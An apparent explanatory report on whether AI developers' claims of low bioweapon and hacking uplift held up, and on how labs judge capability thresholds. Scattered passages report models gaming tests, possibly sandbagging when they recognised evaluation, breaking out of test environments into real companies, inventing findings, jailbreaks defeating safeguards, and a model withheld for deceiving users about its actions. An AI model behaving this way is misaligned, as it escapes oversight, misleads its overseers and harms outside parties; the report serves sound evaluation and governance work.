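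A higher score did not mean the plan would work. When Anthropic asked biologists to design a complete catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview, no participant produced one without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model alone. Leading experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the same system card, reports that none of the biologists' written protocols was complete, but that they averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6.

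How reassuring this is depends on how many critical failures a plan can contain and still work. If one is enough to ruin it, a plan with four is as useless as one with seven, and the improvement has not yet increased the danger. But a biologist who can recognise and repair two or three mistakes is much closer to success with the newer model. An average is also a poor guide to the best plan, which matters most if many people try.

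In September Anthropic described several further tests on Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemistry experts, two thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. Nobody rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

Another test used a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

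This is the most direct evidence that a model can partly replace scarce expertise, which is what CB-2 is now about. It is also very limited, because five teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model, but every team had it, so no one tested that claim.

The testers found that Mythos 5.1 was often too optimistic at first and corrected itself only when challenged. People who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors, and others repeated them. This probably helps explain why Active Site's novices gained so little. It also means that a small gain among novices doesn't show that experts would gain little.

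*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2. It objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability. They estimate that the humans in that test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, measured in money.

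### What a model is compared with

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Reflection cautions that the results aren't statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

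Reflection's comparison is a fair one for deciding whether to release Beam, since a person who couldn't get Beam could use Kimi K3. But it can hide a gradual increase. If ten releases in a row each made people 10% more effective than the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small difference, and people with the tenth model would be

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times as effective as people at the start. Anthropic's fixed comparison with 2023 would reveal the whole increase, though it says less about how much any single release adds.

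Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, compared an unreleased model with an ordinary search engine. Participants had no degree in the subject but had taken at least one relevant college course, except in the nuclear part, which didn't require one. Some wrote an attack plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and some wrote one without it and then used the model to improve their plan. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

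In a trial published in July 2026, the model sometimes gave instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. Yet the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, and not for biological ones. Here again, a model's answers were better than what people managed to do with them. The trial also shows that uplift doesn't have to appear first in biology, even though biology gets most of the attention.

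### Verdicts by date and user

OpenAI's 2024 claim was about GPT-4, and nobody has shown that GPT-4 gave more than mild help. The broader claim, that a model gives little help beyond what users can find on the internet, has to be judged separately for each group of users.

| Date | Users and task | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Biologists and students, planning | GPT-4 gives at most mild uplift (OpenAI) | Held within its stated limits |
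| Mid-2025 | Novices, problems at a computer | Models add little to the internet | Overtaken later |
| Mid-2025 | Novices, laboratory work | Models add little to the internet | Held for very large gains, unresolved for modest ones |
| Late 2026 | Novices, laboratory work | Models add little to the internet | Unresolved |
| 2026 | Trained biologists, planning | Models add little to the internet | Overtaken later |
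| September 2026 | Well-resourced teams, new weapons | Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce specialists (Anthropic) | Held within its stated limits, on thin evidence |

Active Site's mid-2025 laboratory trial doesn't prove that a company's current model is safe, because it used models that are now more than a year old and could have missed a doubling of the odds. The better progress through the steps doesn't prove danger either, because about the same number of people reached the end in both groups.

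These trials don't measure real-world misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its less capable models. The only exception was not biological, and involved someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. People are evidently trying, but an attempt that the company stopped doesn't show how much the model would have helped.

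The most important missing evidence is a laboratory trial with trained biologists. According to METR's article, such a trial would be considerably harder to run than Active Site's, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Money is a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR's article suggests that AI companies could share the cost of running similar trials about twice a year. That schedule would suit models that a company can restrict after release, but finding a danger six months later is of little use if anyone can already download the model.

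## Claims that a model gives little help with hacking

Claims about hacking are easier to test than claims about biological weapons, because researchers can have a model attack a practice network and see how far it gets. Spies and criminals already use AI models, so there is also some evidence from real attacks.

### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-4

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes GPT-4 as offering "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools.

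Before making this claim, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with outside security experts and looked at what the five groups did with their accounts. The groups mostly translated documents, looked up public information, fixed errors in code and drafted phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. Microsoft, which helped identify the groups, described one Chinese group's activity as "a limited exploration", according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its assessment was not independent.

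The evidence had some gaps. Groups that work for governments already employ skilled hackers, so their behaviour shows very little about what a beginner might gain. OpenAI could describe only the accounts it had caught, and its announcement gave no test scores, so readers couldn't tell how small an "incremental" gain was.

The claim was still fair for GPT-4. The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on its practice networks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-4o stopped improving long before it had used up its computing allowance, so more time would not have helped. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report still discussed the risk of AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms a year after OpenAI's announcement.

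OpenAI's full sentence was also a good example of how to make such a claim, because it specified the model, the task and the basis for comparison. The summary at the top of the announcement referred to "our models" and left out the comparison, so someone reading it two years later could easily take it as a statement about AI in general.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a much more serious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The group had misled Claude about who was asking and why, and the safeguards didn't detect this until the attack was well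 under way.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while its operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Outsiders have good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for blaming China and published no technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. It also didn't explain how it measured Claude's share of the work. Anthropic had an incentive to downplay the case because it was an embarrassing failure of its safeguards, but it also used the case to argue that defenders need Claude.

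Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Even if the 80 to 90% figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift, because the group might have managed without Claude. The group was well funded, and Claude mostly ran ordinary hacking tools that anyone could download. Anthropic didn't estimate how many organisations the group would have broken into using only its own staff.

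The report is better evidence of how much labour a model can save attackers. Claude made thousands of requests, at times several per second, and worked on several targets at once. As with tracing anonymous writers, an attacker who can do the same work with much less labour may go after people who weren't worth the trouble before. Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but this was a prediction, since the group it caught was experienced.

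Others have broadly accepted that something like this happened. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report moved from hypothetical scenarios to real incidents, including what foxphilip describes as "semi-autonomous" attacks by states. That description is more careful than Anthropic's, which was of an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

### How big a jump Mythos Preview was

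When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it took the opposite position from OpenAI's in 2024. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, since a company can get a lot of publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell.

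The UK institute's tests partly supported Anthropic. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. On one practice network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. But, as Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The practice networks have no human defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

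Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, two skills that people often confuse. Exploiting a flaw means using it to break into a system, which may still be difficult after the flaw is found.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time, was about three months ahead (one to five months). The intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was better. Epoch AI still judged it much better, partly because the older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models, and newer tests showed a large gap.

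Epoch AI also found that much of the disagreement came from differences between versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The new model's ability may explain the increase, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and more searching would find more flaws even if the model were no better at it than earlier tools.

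Models released before Anthropic's Mythos Preview were already good at hacking. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models, when shown short pieces of code, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw this way is presumably easier than finding it in a large program, so the result doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws unaided.

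Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems any better than earlier tools had. But people had already searched curl with several AI tools, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers.

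Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real, but that it was unclear whether the model had improved at finding them for a fixed amount of money. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Fewer false alarms save human experts a lot of time, and would save an attacker time too.

### How long a restricted release lasts

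Restricting a model delays misuse only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Less than six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that such models "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 29 September 2026). They were describing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

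Several groups have tried to measure the delay more precisely. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gave the range of four to seven months mentioned earlier, with the two ends coming from different kinds of test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate in October.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Months behind the best closed models |
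|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, through most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026, practice networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, but the October figure doesn't show that it is still narrowing. UK AISI had warned that its July results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

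By Epoch AI's measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones, open models may not have matched Mythos Preview yet. GLM-5.3 was available by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with closed models from about March or earlier, shortly before Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had good reason to emphasise how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. But even if the two models aren't quite equal, GLM-5.3 is probably only months behind.

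Uren (2026), in a security newsletter, had already argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate about Mythos moot. Uren underrates the delay that restricting Mythos created. Anthropic's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and a flaw repaired in May is no use to an attacker in September. The restriction therefore helped, provided that the partners repaired what they found and their customers installed the updates.

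Defenders don't have long to install security fixes. In October, Epoch AI researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the cost as roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI didn't report that anyone had attacked Firefox users this way.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. When an open-weight model matches an earlier model's abilities, attackers may therefore be able to afford many more attempts than the earlier model's users could.

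### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released openly in October 2026, so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own scores on a test of exploiting real software flaws.

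| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot removed material about attacks to limit the model's improvement at hacking, which doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The removal could have only a limited effect because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve.

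Moonshot's claim was modest, and by Moonshot's own figures it has **held within its stated limits**. The cuts kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from outscoring DeepSeek's model. The benefit is small, though, because an attacker who wants the better score can download DeepSeek's model instead.

OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with tools that didn't use AI, while Moonshot compared its model with other AI models, as in Reflection's biology trial. A model judged by this newer standard can help an attacker a great deal and still "add nothing" if other models already offer the same help.

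*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until Moonshot published the weights, which it did in November. Outsiders can now test the released model but still can't test the version trained without the cuts, so they have to rely on Moonshot's account of how much difference the cuts made. As with the open-weight protein models, further training might undo the cuts.

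A joint evaluation by the British and American governments found that the previous model, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder, although its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping. If Moonshot's figures are right, any reassurance based on that gap would have been out of date in about three months, because Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks and its successor solved four-fifths.

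### Tests that reached real companies

During 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies while taking hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four such cases. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they hadn't tried to hide what they did.

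Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes another case, in July, in which a model escaped from its test environment and broke into an outside company's network. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it benefits from alarm about AI attackers.

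None of this was misuse, because nobody was trying to harm the companies. The testers assumed that their models couldn't reach anything real, and that assumption was **wrong when made**. They misjudged what their own models could reach from inside, much as people misjudged what someone could reach from outside in the cases of passport chips and hospital records.

The models in these incidents got into real companies without anybody intending it. That also weakens a reasonable objection to tests on practice networks, that success against a simulated company proves little about real ones. The public accounts don't show how well defended the companies were, however, so the UK institute's question about well-defended systems is still unanswered.

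### How much AI contributes to real attacks

In late October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI for "making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Roberts (*Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, 2026) called the theft the start of "a terrifying new era" and predicted that AI would soon make such attacks much worse.

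Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he described most of the attack as familiar tricks, including a fake job interview and a malicious file, and said, "None of it required a model." Segal thought the new element was that Binance had AI tools of its own. The attackers used one of them to help reach two more engineers' computers.

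Segal's account fits the published details better than Zhao's does. Zhao also had an obvious reason to blame AI, since the alternative explanation is that his company's security was poor. Segal has an interest too, because Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, and the attack involved a fake interview. Segal shows that skilled hackers could have carried out most of the theft without AI, but they may still have used it to make some steps quicker or more convincing.

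Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for many years, so another large theft is weak evidence that AI is causing new harm. He gave more weight to a wave of serious software flaws that became public that month, which people had started calling "Black October", and saw it as the moment when the risks began to materialise.

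Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had been more sceptical in September. He accepted that attackers use AI to write phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some parts of an attack. But he had seen little sign that they were routinely using it to create attacks on previously unknown flaws, probably because old, unpatched flaws still work well enough for criminals who want easy money. He expected them to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job for them.

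OpenAI's 2024 claim was fair when made but was **overtaken later**. It held for 21 months if Anthropic's account of the spying campaign is accurate, or 26 months if the tests of Mythos Preview are the first convincing evidence against it. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, a concern that goes far beyond help with translation and debugging.

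How much harm this has done is unresolved. It can't be judged from the number of reported flaws, because that number also rises when defenders use AI to find and repair them. A better measure would be how often attackers use a flaw before a fix exists. Sanabria had seen no increase by mid-September, but he was writing before the October disclosures and only about a week after open-weight models could first be fairly compared with Mythos Preview.

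## How laboratories decide that a model is not dangerous

OpenAI concluded from its own assessment that GPT-4 gave hackers little help, and Anthropic concluded from its own that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce specialists. The leading companies follow roughly the same steps in these self-assessments. Staff decide what harm they are worried about and how much ability would be too much. They choose tests, try to get the model's best performance, compare it with a baseline, reach a judgement and publish it. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

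### Setting the threshold

Companies start with a threat model, which describes who might do severe harm with an AI model and how. They usually consult outside specialists on this, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice. They then set a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with a basic technical background make a biological weapon.

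A company that considers only novice attackers may clear a model that would greatly help a trained biologist, while one that assumes attackers have unlimited patience and a perfect laboratory will flag models as dangerous that help hardly anyone. A loosely worded threshold can also cause false alarms, as the April 2026 wording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold could have done.

Companies can also change a threshold after seeing a result or a competitor's actions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Critics objected to OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable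 safeguards.

There is a case for that line, because one company's caution achieves less if people can get the same help elsewhere. But it means a model could fail OpenAI's requirements one month and pass them the next without having changed. Never revising a threshold would also be a mistake. OpenAI has since called its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Readers therefore need to know which version of the rules a model passed and when the company wrote it.

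### Picking the tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, from cheapest to most expensive.

- **Relative:** Testers compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the company already considers safe.
- **Bottleneck:** Testers check whether the model can do something that experts think stops most attackers, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work.
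- **Threat simulation:** People work through a large part of a harmless imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without it. Active Site's trial was roughly of this kind.

A relative assessment repeats any mistake the company made about the older model. It can also miss a new kind of ability. The Forum warns that a model that has learned to operate a computer may need separate tests even if its ordinary scores are lower. A bottleneck assessment can mislead if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on that choice, but it may be too small to detect a real effect, as Active Site's probably was.

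Most tests are substitutes for what the company fears. High scores on written questions can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, but an easy test can also hide an improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of a hidden improvement. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting problems that required choosing one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

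Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that a better model could not exceed. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. But a reader who saw identical scores for o1 and o3 would naturally have concluded that o3 was no better at virology.

### Getting the model's best performance

Weak elicitation, meaning testing that fails to draw out a model's full abilities, is probably the easiest way to produce false reassurance by accident. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with more effort, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests hadn't shown this. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

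In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI calls it a "measurement failure" when a test avoidably fails to bring out what a model can do. A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again. It also depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model may use. In the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI says testers should report a score like this as what the model achieved within that limit, not as the most it can do.

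OpenAI also suggests reporting what a success costs. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

*c* / *p*

A model with a low score can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts scores only 2%, but if each attempt costs $4, an attacker can expect a success for $200. Repeated attempts work best for hacking, where attackers can easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

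Models can also score too high. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that it had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. A model can also score too high because it saw the answers in training. Faulty questions and refusals lower scores.

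A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research, another testing group, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. In 52% of these runs, however, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its behaviour, while none of the comparison runs showed such signs. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it is honest about its abilities or because it suspected it was being tested.

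### Making the comparison and the judgement

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model did, so the comparison overstates Gemini's performance relative to theirs. A poor baseline can therefore also cause a false alarm, for instance if the human experts have much less time than they would in real life.

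The company then has to decide what the results mean. If it hasn't said in advance which results would count as dangerous, it can describe almost any score as reassuring.

A company can also treat a model as dangerous without first judging whether it is. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. This approach reduces the chance of wrongly calling a model safe but makes false alarms more likely. The company also doesn't have to explain what would have persuaded it that a model was safe.

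*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only the results it got with safeguards switched on. Someone who later finds a jailbreak may get much more from the model than those results suggest.

### How OpenAI judged o3

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 gave results for four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting but didn't state a pass mark. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test close to saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

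OpenAI nevertheless judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biology, though it said its models were "on the cusp" of that level. It did not explain how the four results supported this judgement, or what result would have changed it.

OpenAI's judgement that o3 was not dangerous may well have been right. Active Site's trial, in which novices could use o3 among other models, later gave it some support. But OpenAI didn't have that evidence in April 2025, and the evidence it published suggested, if anything, that the model was dangerous. Perhaps OpenAI believed that a lack of practical skill would still hold novices back. If so, its judgement depended mainly on that belief, and readers needed to see the argument for it.

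OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism publicly. Reed and colleagues note that its framework mentions "indicative thresholds", which are results set in advance as signs that a model may have become dangerous, so the company may have had a pass mark and kept it private. Three months after the o3 report, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, using a different standard of proof from the one it seems to have applied to o3.

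### What three companies disclosed

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard to make such gaps easier to spot. It is a checklist of what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could score well by perfectly describing a useless test.

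Reed and colleagues used the checklist to compare the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Did the report include... | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the virology test? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margins of error on the virology test? | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test? | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation? | No | No | No |
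| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion? | No | No | No |

Reed and colleagues assessed reports against 23 criteria. Sixteen were fully or partly met by at least one report, and no report met any of the other seven. The reports met fewer criteria on individual tests. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one of its o3 tests.

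The companies could fill some of these gaps by copying one another. Google could add human scores, and OpenAI could add margins of error. The details that all three left out are harder to provide and matter more. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's private 33-question test of weapons knowledge covers simple facts or difficult planning. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't say how it would combine them into a verdict.

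Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep test details secret, since a detailed question might help an attacker and elicitation methods can be commercially valuable. STREAM therefore lets a company show the sensitive details to an independent body, which then confirms them in the published report.

The comparison is a little harsh on the companies. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Some developers had published no report for their leading models. The checklist also leaves out human trials, so Anthropic got no credit for running one. All three people who made the comparison helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.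 The reports are from 2025, so the scores may not describe current practice.

### What outside testers can add

Outsiders can repeat a company's tests, run their own, or check whether the results support the conclusion. In a separate report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum lists errors that reviewers should look for in a company's reasoning. These include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and being too confident that attackers can't get round a safeguard.

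How much outside testers can find depends on what the company lets them see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only ask the model questions and read its answers, with very little information about how the company built it. At the middle, they get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At the highest, they can see everything and train the model further, as an attacker might if the weights leaked.

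Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and access would reduce both kinds of error, because testers could find hidden abilities and rerun tests to check whether an alarming result was a fluke. But supervising testers takes staff time, and they might leak company secrets. A malicious tester could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use.

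OpenAI's May guidance asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its programming agent, so that a bare-bones harness doesn't make them look weak. OpenAI also gives METR and Apollo access to the models' written reasoning. A company that tells outsiders how to test its products has an obvious conflict of interest, but much of this advice would tend to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. The guidance also advises testers to discount successes gained through flaws in a test, which is correct, though it works in the company's favour.

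Testing a model doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits, with four levels of assurance, that would also cover a company's records and decisions. They describe their estimates of what these audits would cost as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
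| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless testing and cherry-picked results | Secret models and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception |
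| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Completely new ways of evading auditors |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They hoped the second would be ready by the middle of the year and recommended it for the most advanced companies. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. Several of them work for groups that assess AI companies and could benefit from more auditing.

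A second-level audit would have helped most with o3. Auditors would have repeated some of OpenAI's tests and read the records of its decision, so they could have reported whether OpenAI had a pass mark and kept to it. A first-level audit would have relied mostly on OpenAI's own account. Even a good audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it.

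### What the law requires

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was preparing to follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The California act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed.

The European code asks companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" model access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They match its references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and more innovative methods to their own three levels of access, but a company could argue for a less demanding interpretation. They also note that companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires.

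OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet these rules, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework but isn't identical to it. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the legal version depends on how much computing power went into a model, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. OpenAI also says some of its practices go beyond what the law demands, so it could presumably drop those without breaking the law. In practice, companies still choose their own capability thresholds and decide whether a model has reached one.

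### A model that OpenAI did not release

Companies sometimes act on bad results. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* also cites the Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports Jain as saying that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations.

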